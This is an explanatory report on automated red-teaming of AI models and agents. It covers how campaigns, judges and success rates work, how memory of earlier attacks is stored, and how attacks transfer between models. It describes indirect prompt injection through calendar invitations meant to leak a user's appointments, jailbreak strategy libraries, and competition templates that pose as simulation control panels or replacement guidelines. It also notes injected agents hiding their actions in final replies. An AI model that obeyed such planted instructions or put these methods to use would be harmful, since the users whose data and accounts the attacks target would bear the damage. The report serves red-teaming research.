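# Learning across campaigns in automated red-teaming: how findings from earlier adversarial tests guide later ones

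## What is an automated red-teaming campaign, and what is transfer between campaigns?

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find out how it fails. The word comes from military exercises in which one team plays the enemy. For AI, the glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in a system, often in a controlled setting and together with the system's developers. Everyday use of the term is looser, and *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns against treating red-teaming as another name for AI testing in general, since it is one phase of a broader process.

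Human experts can do this work by hand, but *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes manual red-teaming as expensive, hard to reproduce and difficult to scale across model versions. A fixed benchmark is easier to rerun, but it covers only the failures its builders knew about.

Automated red-teaming uses a language model as the attacker. In early work by Perez and colleagues (2022), the model simply wrote test prompts. According to *TriPlay-RL* (2026), such prompts lacked variety and made poor use of queries to the target, the system under test. Later methods turned the task into a search, in which the target's response to one attack shapes the next. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (2025) lists the components as an attacker model, a target model and a judge. The attacker must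 be able to send inputs to the target and read its outputs, but it needs no access to the target's internals.

A campaign is one search of this kind, with one target, a fixed budget and a fixed test of success. Researchers who study learning across campaigns want to know whether a later search can benefit from an earlier one.

### The loop of one campaign

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that can read their calendars and send email on their behalf. When an employee asks for a summary of tomorrow's meetings, the assistant reads each calendar entry and writes the summary. Anyone outside the company can send the employee an invitation, which appears in the calendar with whatever the sender typed in the description field. A tester wants to know whether an outsider could use that field to make the assistant email the employee's private appointments to an outside address.

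The target here is the whole assistant, which consists of a language model and its harness. The harness is the software around the model that supplies the standing instructions, fetches calendar entries, sends mail when the model's output calls for it, and keeps any memory that lasts between sessions. The text in the description field is the payload. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for automated red-teaming tools, distinguishes the payload from the attack objective (here, the leaked appointments) and from the attack surface, the place the attacker can reach (here, the invitation).

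*The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) gives pseudocode for the loop. In the calendar example, the attacker model first proposes an invitation. The testing program puts it into a fresh copy of the calendar, sends the employee's ordinary request and records everything the assistant does. The judge then decides from the record whether the attack worked. If it did, the search on this case ends. If it failed, the attacker uses a written criticism of the attempt and the history of earlier attempts to write a new invitation. After K failures, the search stops and the case counts as unbroken.

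The fresh copy matters because, as Zhou and colleagues note, attacks can change stored data and so influence later runs. For example, a forged meeting left over from the third attempt would change the calendar used in the fourth.

Campaigns differ in when they stop. A loop that ends at the first success on each case measures how easily the target breaks, but not how many other attacks would work. Wei and colleagues instead aim to find a whole set of attacks within a fixed limit. They add constraints on diversity and on coverage of threat categories, so that rewordings of the same attack don't count as separate findings.

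The calendar attack is an indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants an instruction in content that the assistant will read later. In a direct attack, the attacker is the user and types to the assistant. NIST attributes indirect injection to generative models receiving instructions and data through the same channel, so a sentence in an invitation reaches the assistant in much the same form as a sentence from the employee. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) formalises a direct attack as a series of user messages, each of which can respond to the target's last reply. It formalises an indirect attack as an edit to one designated part of a file, web page or tool response, with the user's task left unchanged.

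Actual tests have included cases much like the invented one. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public attack competition. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and a spoofed marketing message in the inbox is meant to make the assistant mark an important deadline notice as read.

### Judges and success rates

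A campaign's results are only as reliable as its judge, the program or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. For the calendar assistant, a sensible judge checks the outbox for sent messages. The assistant's reply is poor evidence because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, an agent can claim a disclosure that never happened, and its reply may show no sign of a harmful effect.

Judges that check real actions can still score the same run differently. Suppose the assistant emails out the appointments but never delivers the summary. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SIR*, would count this as a failed attack because they also require the agent to complete the user's task. If the assistant delivers the summary but mentions the email it sent, the attack would fail in most of the competition's scenarios, because Dziemian and colleagues also required the agent's final reply to conceal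 what had happened.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks, or of test cases, in which the target does the harmful thing. The number depends heavily on the denominator. Dziemian and colleagues divide successful attacks by all attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that ASRs generally give the share of attack goals that the attacker met, and that studies allow different numbers of tries per goal. If an attack works with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. An invitation that works one time in twenty has an ASR of 5% per attempt, but an expected ASR of 64% if the tester sends it twenty times and counts any success.

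Errors by the judge distort comparisons too. If the true success rate is α, and the judge correctly labels a share TPR of the successes and wrongly flags a share FPR of the failures, the reported rate will average TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues work through a case in which attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. On one system the judge flags more failures than it misses successes, so the reported rate is 60%. On the other it misses more successes than it flags failures, and the reported rate is 46%. The same problem can arise when comparing an attack's success rate on its old target with its rate on a new one.

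### Three claims about transfer

Transfer means that something learned on one target or task also works on a new one. NIST calls attacks "transferable" if they affect models other than the one the attacker found them on, and "universal" if they work across a range of separate queries. People who say that red-teaming results transfer may be making any of three claims, each of which needs a different experiment to test.

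Suppose the campaign against the calendar assistant (assistant A) produced an invitation disguised as a notice from the IT department. The tester now moves on to assistant B, which another company runs with its own model and harness.

The simplest claim is payload transfer, meaning that the same invitation, character for character, also works on B. The tester can check this by replaying the invitation on B, but one success or failure proves little because the same target can behave differently from run to run. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, some failed. A fair test replays the invitation repeatedly on both assistants and compares the success rates.

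Claiming that A and B share a weakness means claiming that B fails for the same reason as A, though it may take a different payload to trigger the failure. To support this claim, the tester has to state the reason, write new attacks that exploit it, and check that B's failures depend on it.

The third claim, cheaper search, is that experience from the campaign against A lets the tester find B's failures with fewer attempts. Testing this requires two campaigns against B with the same budget, attacker model and judge. One starts with no earlier findings (a cold start), and the other starts with what the campaign against A produced (a warm start).

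A payload can transfer between two targets that don't share a weakness. Suppose A obeys any instruction it finds in a description field, while B ignores instructions in invitations unless they look like IT notices. The same text works on both, but only B is affected by the IT disguise. Checking whether IT notices are genuine would protect B, but A would still be vulnerable to an invitation without the disguise.

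Payload transfer also does not guarantee that a search will take fewer attempts. If the tester has stored 500 old invitations and exactly one works on B, replaying them in random order takes about 250 attempts on average to reach it, while a cold start might have found a failure in 40.

Two assistants can share a weakness even when a payload doesn't transfer between them. Suppose both obey instructions in invitations, but B's harness discards the description field and passes on only the title, time and place. The old invitation fails, but a new one with a short instruction in the place field succeeds. A tester who only replays old attacks would probably record B as safe. Mao and colleagues start from this ambiguity, since a reused attack may fail because the weakness is absent or because the stored attack is a poor match for the target. Zhou and colleagues see the same problem with entire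 testing tools, where a clean result can mean that the agent resisted or that the tool never tested the weakness.

In that same situation, experience from A could even make the search in B worse than a cold start, which is called negative transfer. An attacker model whose notes from A are all about description fields may use most of its budget rewriting text that B's harness discards, while a cold-start attacker tries the other fields sooner.

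An earlier campaign can also reduce the number of attempts a later one needs when neither its payloads nor the weakness it found carries over. Suppose B ignores every instruction in every invitation, so the old payloads fail and the old weakness is absent. The attacker still has a list of approaches that wasted attempts against A, and a record of how it worked out early on which of the assistant's tools could send data outside. Using these, the attacker discovers in 30 attempts, rather than the 90 needed when starting from scratch, that B will share the whole calendar with anyone who asks to reschedule a meeting.

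Some systems store experience to achieve this sort of gain. *AgenticRed* (2026) uses the term "generational knowledge" for information passed from earlier agents to later ones to guide the search and prevent repeated mistakes. *JailbreakSkill* (2026) puts requests that exhaust their first query budget into a failure memory, along with a record of what the attacker tried, and a later stage continues from there.

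### Four axes of reuse

Mao and colleagues describe a test setting by its scenario, model and harness. Researchers can test the reuse of earlier findings by changing one of these while holding the other two fixed. They can also test reuse across time.

- A new task: the assistant stays the same, but the employee asks it to find a free afternoon, or the attacker wants a meeting deleted instead of leaked.
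- A new model: the company keeps its harness and switches to another vendor's language model.
- A new harness: the same model runs inside a different product, with other tools, permissions and data fields.
- A later version of the same model: the vendor trains the model further and the company installs the update.

These changes can invalidate old findings in different ways. A new harness can break a payload without removing the model's weakness, as B's discarded description field did. A new model may not have the weakness, even if every field and tool stays the same. A later version is a special case because the vendor may have trained it against the attacks that testers reported. If so, an old attack that stops working suggests the repair worked. But the company may also ship harness changes in the same release, which makes it hard to tell which change mattered.

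"New task" also covers a wide range. It can mean a new case of a familiar kind or something less familiar, such as a user workflow that had not appeared during discovery, which Xiong and colleagues used in one of their tests. These tests all rely on held-out cases, which the researchers keep out of discovery and use only to measure reuse. Mao and colleagues allow one attack on each held-out case, with no retries or feedback. Because this design excludes new searches, it isolates the effect of reuse but cannot show whether a new search would have taken less effort.

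### What a cold start costs

Developers care about transfer between campaigns because the systems they test keep changing. NIST cautions that an evaluation measures a model's vulnerability at a particular moment, and that the assessment may change when new attacks appear, developers collect more data after training, or the model's capabilities improve. For agents, Mao and colleagues argue that each deployment update changes how attacks lead to harm. They add that when a method stores only working attacks, every new round of testing has to start the search from scratch.

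Starting each campaign from scratch takes a lot of time and computing, because each attempt against an agent is a full working session. In their experiments, Mao and colleagues capped a single attack at 500,000 input tokens (word fragments that the model reads), 50,000 output tokens and ten minutes. A campaign against the calendar assistant with 100 cases and up to ten attempts per case could require 1,000 sessions. These would take almost a week if they ran one after another and each reached the time limit. A company that updates its assistant every month would repeat this twelve times a year, partly to relearn that the same crude approaches fail.

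Keeping the lessons from a campaign also takes resources. If analysing the original campaign takes as many resources as running 300 sessions, and each later campaign then needs 100 fewer sessions, the developer breaks even at the third update, provided the lessons still hold by then.

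## What do red-teaming systems keep from earlier tests?

Whether a campaign's lessons are worth keeping depends partly on how the developer stores them. After the campaign against the calendar assistant, the developer could store the invitation that worked, a tally of which kinds of attack worked, a general description of the trick, a full log of the search, an explanation of why the assistant obeyed, or an attacker model trained on the whole campaign. These are listed roughly from most specific to most general. The specific items are ready to use but stop working easily when the target changes, while the general ones apply more widely but take more work to check or turn into an attack.

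### From exact payloads to trained weights

A stored payload is useful for checking a repair because replaying it takes one attempt and needs no attacker model. But a small change in the target can break it, as happened with assistant B, which discarded the description field.

Storing many attack prompts helps only if they differ. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan and colleagues, 2024) keeps its prompts in a grid, with one cell for each combination of harm category and attack style. A new prompt competes only with the prompt already in its cell, so rewordings of one strong attack can't displace the prompts in other cells. But the variety is limited to categories the designers thought of. *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) counts eight preset strategies in Rainbow Teaming, including emotional manipulation and wordplay.

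A record of methods stores how often each method worked, without the text of the attempts. It might show that fake IT notices worked in 12 of 40 tries against assistant A, and forged meeting requests in 2 of 40. Such a table takes little storage space, and a system can use it to choose what to try first on any target. However, the ranking comes from the old target, and the system can't use the table to find methods that aren't already in it.

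A strategy library describes approaches in words, such as "disguise the instruction as a routine notice from a department the employee trusts". The attacker model writes a new payload each time, so an entry still works when the field, wording or product changes. The drawback is that results depend on how well that model writes.

A trajectory is the whole sequence of attempts, replies and tool calls, often ending with the attacker's written reflection. It includes the exact payloads, but the part most likely to carry over to later tests is the order of steps, such as how the attacker responded to a refusal. Trajectories are long, so a system has to choose a few to show the attacker.

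An explanation states why the attack worked, for example that the assistant treats text in calendar fields as if the employee had typed it. It covers attacks nobody has written yet, and a tester can check it on a new target. It can also be wrong, since a successful attack doesn't show why it worked. Mao and colleagues build their method around such explanations.

Training stores experience in the attacker model's weights. The attacker then doesn't have to look anything up and may handle cases unlike any on record, but nobody can see what it learned or delete a single outdated lesson. *AgenticRed* describes two further problems with attackers trained by reinforcement learning, in which successful attacks earn a reward. Successes against strong targets are too rare to teach the attacker much, while an attacker trained on weak targets has plenty to learn from but tends to overfit and then do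 poorly against stronger ones.

Researchers usually build and evaluate a red-teaming system's memory on one benchmark, and often against one target. A run through one benchmark against one target is a single campaign, so a gain there shows that the system learns from one test case to the next. It is only weak evidence that the memory would help in the next campaign.

### AutoDAN-Turbo: strategies from gains in score

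AutoDAN-Turbo (Liu et al., October 2024) searches for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. An attacker model writes the prompts, a scorer model rates how harmful each response is, and a summariser model writes up what worked. AutoDAN-Turbo defines a strategy as text that raises the score when the attacker adds it to a prompt.

The system starts with a warm-up on 50 harmful requests. For each request, the attacker writes prompts without any strategies to guide it until a score passes 8.5 or it runs out of attempts. The system logs every prompt, response and score, then draws pairs of log entries at random. If the second entry in a pair has the higher score, the summariser compares the two prompts and records the difference as a strategy, with a name, a short definition and the better prompt as an example. The system also gives the summariser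 the names and definitions already in the library so that it doesn't add the same strategy twice. This is a fairly loose way to identify what raised the score, because two prompts usually differ in several respects and the scorer can be wrong.

The system files each strategy under the target's response to the weaker prompt. It converts that response into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. If a target refuses a new attempt in much the same way, the change that helped last time may help again. For example, the system would retrieve a strategy filed under "I can't share details with outside addresses" whenever a target gave a similar refusal, even if the request had nothing to do with calendars.

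To retrieve strategies, the system embeds the target's latest response, finds the 2k entries with the most similar keys, and keeps the k that brought the largest gains in score. If the best gain was above 5, the attacker receives that strategy with an instruction to use it. If the best gain was between 2 and 5, the attacker receives every strategy in that range and may combine them. If none reached 2, the attacker receives the strategies as ones to avoid, with an instruction to try something new. The first attempt on each request uses no strategy because there is no response yet.

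After the warm-up, Liu and colleagues ran the system five times through HarmBench, a benchmark of 400 harmful requests, adding strategies as it went. They then froze the library and ran HarmBench once more to measure the success rate. With the stronger of two attacker models, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on an average of 57.7% of requests across eight targets, compared with 33.1% for Rainbow Teaming. The system had already been run on these same requests, although the baselines had the same total number of iterations. On requests from other datasets, the success rate fell by less than 4%, so the strategies don't seem to work only on the requests that produced them.

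Changing the target is a harder test. Liu and colleagues took a library of 21 strategies from a run with Llama-2-7B and used it against other models without updating it. With Llama-2-7B still as the attacker, attacks succeeded on 27.5% of requests against the original target and on between 31.8% and 48.0% against six others. They call this strong transferability, but they had no comparison run that started without the library, so the new targets may simply have been easier to break. The choice of attacker also made a big difference. Against Llama-3-70B, the same 21 strategies succeeded on 41.3% of requests when Llama-2-7B wrote the prompts and 58.8% when Llama-3-70B wrote them. When Liu and colleagues let the library grow on each new target, Llama-2-7B added no strategies and its results barely changed. The other attackers added between 2 and 14 strategies, and their success rates rose by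 0.8 to 4.9 percentage points.

Libraries built this way can also stall. In one experiment, the system went 3,000 iterations without finding a new strategy. Liu and colleagues then added seven strategies from human researchers, and the library grew by 14 entries, from 56 to 70. The attack success rate on GPT-4 Turbo rose from 88.5% to 93.4%. Adding the same seven strategies at the start, when the library was empty, helped less.

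In 2024, AutoDAN-Turbo beat PAIR, a method that refines each prompt from feedback and keeps no memory between requests, on all eight targets. *AgenticRed* lists later HarmBench results that mostly reverse this order. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeds on 15.5% of requests against GPT-5.1, compared with 72.5% for PAIR, and on 0.5% against DeepSeek-R1, compared with 82.5% for PAIR. AutoDAN-Turbo's strategy library did not make up for whatever else was different in these tests. The figures come from a separate study's rerun of both methods, so the strategies may have aged, or the rerun may have built a poorer library.

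### AutoRedTeamer: which combinations work, and at what cost

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, March 2025) instead stores results for ready-made attack methods. Each method is a program that rewrites a test prompt in one way, such as turning it into a role play, adding an appeal to authority or encoding key words. The attacker can apply several in a row, and the stored results help it learn which combinations are worth the computation they take.

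The system's memory has three parts. A long-term store holds past test cases and the attacks the system chose for them. A table tracks each attack's success rate, query cost and number of uses. A short-term store lists what the system has already tried on the current case. When a new case arrives, the system uses embeddings to find similar past cases, then looks up what worked on them and the success rates of different combinations. A language model then picks the next attack and writes a justification. It weighs past success against query cost, and it also tries neglected attacks so that it doesn't rely only on the few that succeeded early.

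Zhou, Wu and colleagues tested the memory by rerunning the system with a part removed (an ablation). They targeted GPT-4o, using test cases from HarmBench.

| How the system chose attacks | Cases broken | Queries | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with memory | 69% | 16 | 19,000 |
| Language model without memory | 43% | 24 | 26,000 |
| At random | 12% | 20 | 23,000 |

The version with memory broke more cases and used fewer tokens. If the token counts are averages per test case, it used about 28,000 tokens for each case it broke, compared with 60,000 without memory and 190,000 with random selection. Memory accounts for 26 of the 57 percentage points between the best and worst versions. The other 31 come from the language model's ability to match attacks to prompts, which it has before the campaign starts.

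This is good evidence that memory helps within a campaign, though it comes from only one target. The memory can also start with data from earlier red-teaming sessions, but the ablation doesn't test that.

Another experiment suggests that a single combination of attacks may capture much of what the memory learned. Success rates recorded during a search can mislead because the system tries different combinations on different prompts, so Zhou, Wu and colleagues took the ten best combinations for Llama-3.1-70B from the memory and ran each one separately on HarmBench. The best, an expert-written jailbreak combined with an encoding attack, succeeded in 83% of cases, compared with 82% for the full system, which chose attacks case by case. The 83% is slightly inflated because the combination was picked as the best of ten on the same benchmark, but a tester with a similar target could reasonably start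 with that combination.

AutoRedTeamer also learns from other people's campaigns by reading their papers. A separate agent searches an academic database for jailbreaking papers from the past year and scores them on novelty, difference from the attacks already in the toolbox, and reported results. It uses the highest-scoring papers to propose attacks that need no access to the target's internals, and it combines ideas from several papers into new attacks. It then codes each attack and tests it on part of HarmBench, revising the code if the attack succeeds less than 30% of the time. The agent adds attacks that pass to the toolbox, along with their initial success rates.

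The toolbox began with four human-made attacks, and the agent added eight. On Llama-3.1-70B, the system succeeded in 75% of cases with only the human-made attacks, 78% with only the agent's additions and 82% with both. Adding the new attacks took 82 queries, while Zhou, Wu and colleagues estimate that building AutoDAN-Turbo's library took about 60,000. The 82 queries don't include the work that went into the papers behind the new attacks.

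Liu and colleagues found that AutoDAN-Turbo, once its library was built, needed an average of 6.7 queries per successful attack, against 52.6 for PAIR. At that rate, a library that took 60,000 queries to build makes up for them after about 1,300 successful attacks, which is more than three times the number of requests in HarmBench. This estimate is rough, since the two papers may count queries differently.

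AutoRedTeamer, which has the cheaper memory, beat AutoDAN-Turbo on Llama-3.1-70B (82% to 67%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (28% to 2%), but lost to it on GPT-4o (69% to 76%).

### RedCodeAgent: whole trajectories

*RedCodeAgent* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2025) attacks coding agents, which write and run programs. An attack succeeds only if it gets past the agent's refusal and the agent's code runs and does the damage. The test program therefore inspects a sandbox afterwards to check, for example, whether a protected file has been deleted.

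When an attack succeeds, RedCodeAgent saves a memory entry with five parts:

- the risk scenario, such as deleting sensitive files
- a description of the specific risk
- the trajectory, which includes each tool the attacker used, its reason for choosing that tool, the time it took, and the target's replies
- the final verdict
- the attacker's reflection on the whole attempt

Failures don't go into memory, so it contains no direct warnings about dead ends.

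To find useful past cases, the system compares the new case's scenario and description with those of every stored entry. It measures each match by cosine similarity, which is higher for texts with closer meanings, and subtracts a penalty for long trajectories:

score = scenario similarity + description similarity − 0.02 × trajectory length

For example, an old case that matches the new one with similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 but took ten steps would score 1.50. A looser match with similarities of 0.8 and 0.8 that took three steps would score 1.54 and rank higher because it took fewer steps. The attacker sees the top three entries before it starts.

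Guo and colleagues ran 810 test cases, 30 for each of 27 scenarios, in shuffled order with and without memory. Attacks on a coding agent called OpenCodeInterpreter succeeded in 70.3% of cases with memory and 61.2% without. Against a second agent, built on the ReAct design, the rates were 77.8% and 68.0%.

They also tested an attacker that could use only memories from the same scenario. It did slightly better than the attacker with shared memory on the first agent (72.5%) and slightly worse on the second (75.9%), so access to memories from other scenarios made little difference. Most of the benefit seems to come from having recently broken a close variant of the same case, which is a much easier kind of reuse than applying findings to a new target.

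Guo and colleagues came close to testing a warm start when they loaded 36 successful entries into memory before the run against OpenCodeInterpreter. The attacker succeeded in 70.9% of cases, compared with 72.5% when it started with an empty memory. They suggest that the attacker finds effective strategies on its own, so the extra entries add little. The test may also have hidden a benefit. With 30 cases per scenario, an attacker that starts with an empty memory soon collects its own entries, so a faster start would barely change the average over all 810 cases. Counting the attempts needed for the first few successes in each scenario would have been more informative.

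### AgenticRed: memory across generations of attackers

In the three designs above, people wrote the attacking system, which adds to its memory as it runs. In *AgenticRed*, from January 2026, a language model writes the attacking systems. In each generation, it programs three new systems, tests them on 16 HarmBench requests and runs the best one on 50. That system goes into an archive with its score, and the model uses the archive when it designs the next generation.

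Besides the archive, the system keeps two stores of prompts that pass from one generation to the next. Before launching an attack, it checks whether the prompt is in the store of failures and skips it if so. Because the store holds exact prompts, the system could still try a reworded version of one that failed.

An optional mode uses the store of successful prompts to reward variety, without Rainbow Teaming's fixed categories. It measures a successful prompt's novelty as its average distance, in embedding space, from its k nearest neighbours among earlier successes. An attacking system's fitness is the average novelty of its successful prompts, so a system that keeps producing close copies of old attacks scores badly even if they all work. In tests of this mode, successful attacks spread further apart with each generation, but the designs of the attacking systems remained much alike. For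 example, every generation in one ten-generation run used attack templates.

After the attack success rate levelled off, later generations needed fewer queries per success. *AgenticRed* attributes this to the accumulated knowledge, which is plausible, but none of the ablations removes the two prompt stores. They vary the attacker model, the model that designs the systems, the starting archive and the number of candidates. The starting archive mattered a lot. It held two systems based on published human designs, and when the researchers removed the stronger one, progress stopped after the second generation.

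Both prompt stores start empty in every run, so no prompts carry over to the next campaign, but the winning program does. The best program evolved against Llama-2-7B succeeded on 100% of held-out HarmBench requests against GPT-5.1 and 48% against Claude Haiku 4.5, with no retuning. The program starts a new search for each request, so the number of queries it needs also depends on the target. It averaged 94 queries per success on GPT-5.1 and 736 on Claude Haiku 4.5.

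## Do attacks found on one agent work on another?

The best program in *AgenticRed* has to run a new search for every request. Replaying finished attacks word for word on another agent takes less work. Researchers have tried this with thousands of attacks, many from public competitions in which people attack AI agents for prize money.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Dziemian and colleagues report on the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week competition on a platform owned by Gray Swan, which sells red-teaming tools. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. The agents called tools in 18 scenarios, wrote code in 15 and operated a computer screen in 8. In each scenario, the participant controlled one piece of content, such as an email, and could see the conversation so far and the exact harmful action to aim for. Participants succeeded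 8,648 times, and success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Automated tools also build on human-submitted attacks like these. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan trained its automated attacker, Shade, partly on techniques from its competition platform. Gray Swan also trained Shade against Claude models, so the report advises caution when comparing Shade's results across models. On a model from another developer, a low score could mean that the model is robust or that attacks tuned on Claude don't transfer to it.

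After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each pair of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They replayed the attacks on all 13 models and on two others, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 with step-by-step reasoning turned off. Four of the 15 models can't read images, so they received only the 2,449 attacks that didn't involve a computer screen.

The results form a grid called a transfer matrix. Each row is a source model, on which participants found attacks, and each column is a target model, on which the researchers replayed them. Each cell gives the share of the source model's attacks that worked on the target model. A row shows how widely the attacks found on one model work, and a column shows how vulnerable one model is to attacks from each source. On the diagonal, the source and target are the same model, so those cells show how often attacks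 worked again on the model where they were found.

Attacks from robust models transferred much better than attacks from vulnerable ones:

| Source of the attacks | Number of attacks | Success on Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | at least 50% (rerun) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | over 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 109, 163 and 182 | 1–5% | over 10% |
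| Qwen3 VL | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

The averages for each target hide some of this, because most of the attacks were found on vulnerable models, including 344 on Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. Opus 4.5 failed on 2.5% of the whole set, or about 67 attacks, but the set includes 44 that were found on Opus itself. At a rerun success rate of at least 50%, those 44 account for at least 22 of the failures. Attacks found on other models therefore broke Opus at most about 45 times in 2,635 tries, or 1.7%.

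### Why the rerun rate matters

The diagonal, which shows how often attacks work when replayed on their source model, is a fairer baseline than 100%. Every attack in the set had succeeded on its source, but it might not succeed there every time. Suppose an attack works half the time on each of two models. It enters the set after succeeding on the source, then works in 50% of replays on the target. Compared with a baseline of 100%, it would seem half as effective on the target, although the two models are equally vulnerable.

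Of the 44 attacks found on Opus 4.5, 44% worked on the most resistant of the other models. How much transfer this shows depends on how often the attacks work when rerun on Opus itself. If the rerun rate was 100%, more than half of the attacks failed to transfer. If it was 50%, the other model was 88% as vulnerable to these attacks as Opus (44 ÷ 50), and if it was 70%, the other model was 63% as vulnerable. On the most vulnerable model, 81% worked, so these attacks may have been more reliable there than on Opus.

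The same check shows that unreliable attacks can't explain why those found on Qwen3 VL transferred poorly. Dziemian and colleagues describe the success rate when attacks were rerun on Qwen3 VL as comparable to the 50% or more they saw on the Claude and GPT models. Only 1% of the Qwen3 VL attacks worked on Sonnet 4.5, about one-fiftieth of the rate on Qwen3 VL itself.

Dziemian and colleagues ran each attack only once per model, so the rate for a whole row is more informative than the result for any single attack. They recommend repeated runs in future.

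### Why do attacks on robust models transfer better?

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that overcome strong safety training exploit fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions, while attacks on vulnerable models often rely on simpler tricks. The matrix is consistent with this explanation, but other causes could produce much the same pattern.

One possible explanation is chance, since the top row contains only 44 attacks. If they were independent, an observed rate of 44% would be compatible with a true rate of about 30% to 59%, and 81% with about 67% to 90%. The real uncertainty is larger because the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so many attacks probably have the same author. Still, the trend also appears in rows with 109 to 182 attacks, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern.

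The mix of scenarios is a bigger problem. In the main part of the competition, participants broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios, compared with all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks from Opus therefore come mostly from scenarios in which even the most robust model can fail, and other models might fail there under almost any competent attack. Attacks from Qwen3 VL probably cover many more scenarios, including some in which nobody broke Opus. This difference would widen the gap between the two rows, but it probably doesn't account for all of it. If Qwen's attacks are spread evenly across the 41 scenarios, nearly 90 of them come from the 13 in which participants broke Opus, and virtually all of those attacks still didn't work on Opus.

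Participants may also have carried ideas between models. Someone with a working attack on a weak model could try it on Opus. If it succeeded, it could enter the Opus row when it had already worked on another model. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that this may inflate the transfer rates. Participants probably did reuse attacks this way, since successes against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply at about the time that participants found templates that worked on many models. The platform hid the models' names, but participants could still try the same text on every model in the list.

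However, the same asymmetry appears in an experiment with no participants. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on a fixed set of 630 combinations of task and injected text. An attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link. On average, 82.5% of the attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other models, compared with 39.1% of those that worked on DeepSeek-R1.

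The fixed set also makes it possible to check how much of the asymmetry is just arithmetic. Let N(A) be the number of attacks that work on model A, N(B) the number that work on model B, and N(A and B) the number that work on both. Then:

transfer from A to B = N(A and B) ÷ N(A)

transfer from B to A = N(A and B) ÷ N(B)

The numerator of the transfer rate, the number of attacks that worked on both models, is the same in both directions, so the rate is higher for attacks found on the model with fewer successful attacks against it. GPT-5 failed on 13% of the combinations, or roughly 80, and DeepSeek-R1 failed on 43%, or about 270. Of the attacks that worked on GPT-5, 88.8% also worked on DeepSeek-R1. The rate in the other direction is therefore just over a quarter, and it would have been only about 30% even if every attack that worked on GPT-5 had also worked on DeepSeek-R1.

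If the two models failed independently, 43% of the attacks that worked on GPT-5 would also have worked on DeepSeek-R1. The actual rate is about twice that, and the rate in the other direction is also about twice what chance would produce. The two models tend to fail on the same combinations, and GPT-5 fails less often. Some attacks being stronger than others, or some tasks being easier to hijack, would be enough to explain this. Korgul and colleagues describe the attacks that break the strongest model as an approximate subset of those that break weaker ones, which we would expect under either explanation.

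The Arena's attacks were not a fixed set, so the equations don't apply exactly, but succeeding on Opus is still a much harder test for an attack than succeeding on Qwen. The results are good evidence that attacks that succeed on robust models transfer better, but weak evidence that they exploit a different kind of weakness.

A better test would match attacks by strength. Suppose an attack found on Opus and another found on Qwen each work half the time on Kimi K2 in the same scenario. If attacks differ only in strength, the two should work about equally often on Grok 4. If the Opus attacks consistently did better across many such pairs, that would support the idea that they exploit a more general weakness.

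Chat models show a similar asymmetry. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) took jailbreak templates found by an automated search and replayed them on a group of open models. The templates transferred much less well to the largest model, which has 120 billion parameters, than to the others.

Korgul and colleagues conclude that an adversary can develop attacks on the most robust agent and expect them to work on weaker ones. That is true, but breaking a single weak target this way may take more attempts than attacking it directly. At a 0.5% success rate, finding an attack that works on Opus 4.5 takes about 200 attempts. If that attack has a 44–81% chance of working on a particular other model, each working attack on that model takes roughly 250 to 450 attempts. Attacking directly took about 100 attempts per success on Sonnet 4.5 and 12 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Starting with Opus is worthwhile when a tester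 has many targets, or when someone else has already found the attacks.

### Templates that work in many scenarios

The matrix replays each attack in its original scenario. To find attacks that work across scenarios with only small changes, Dziemian and colleagues converted the successful attacks into embeddings and linked any two with a cosine similarity above 0.8. They kept the five groups of linked attacks that covered at least three scenarios.

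The largest of the five groups contains 63 attacks, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. These attacks present the agent's surroundings as a simulation with its own control panel, so that the agent treats the planted text as a privileged instruction. The other four groups each contain 6 to 19 attacks in 3 to 8 scenarios. They include fake formal documents presented as replacements for the agent's guidelines, and harmless text that leads into a malicious command.

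*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), says that such attacks may exploit weaknesses that models share in how they follow instructions. The success of one template on nine models is some evidence for this. But the groups contain only successful attacks, so they don't show how often the templates failed. A template tried in every scenario on every model could end up in a large group even with a fairly low success rate.

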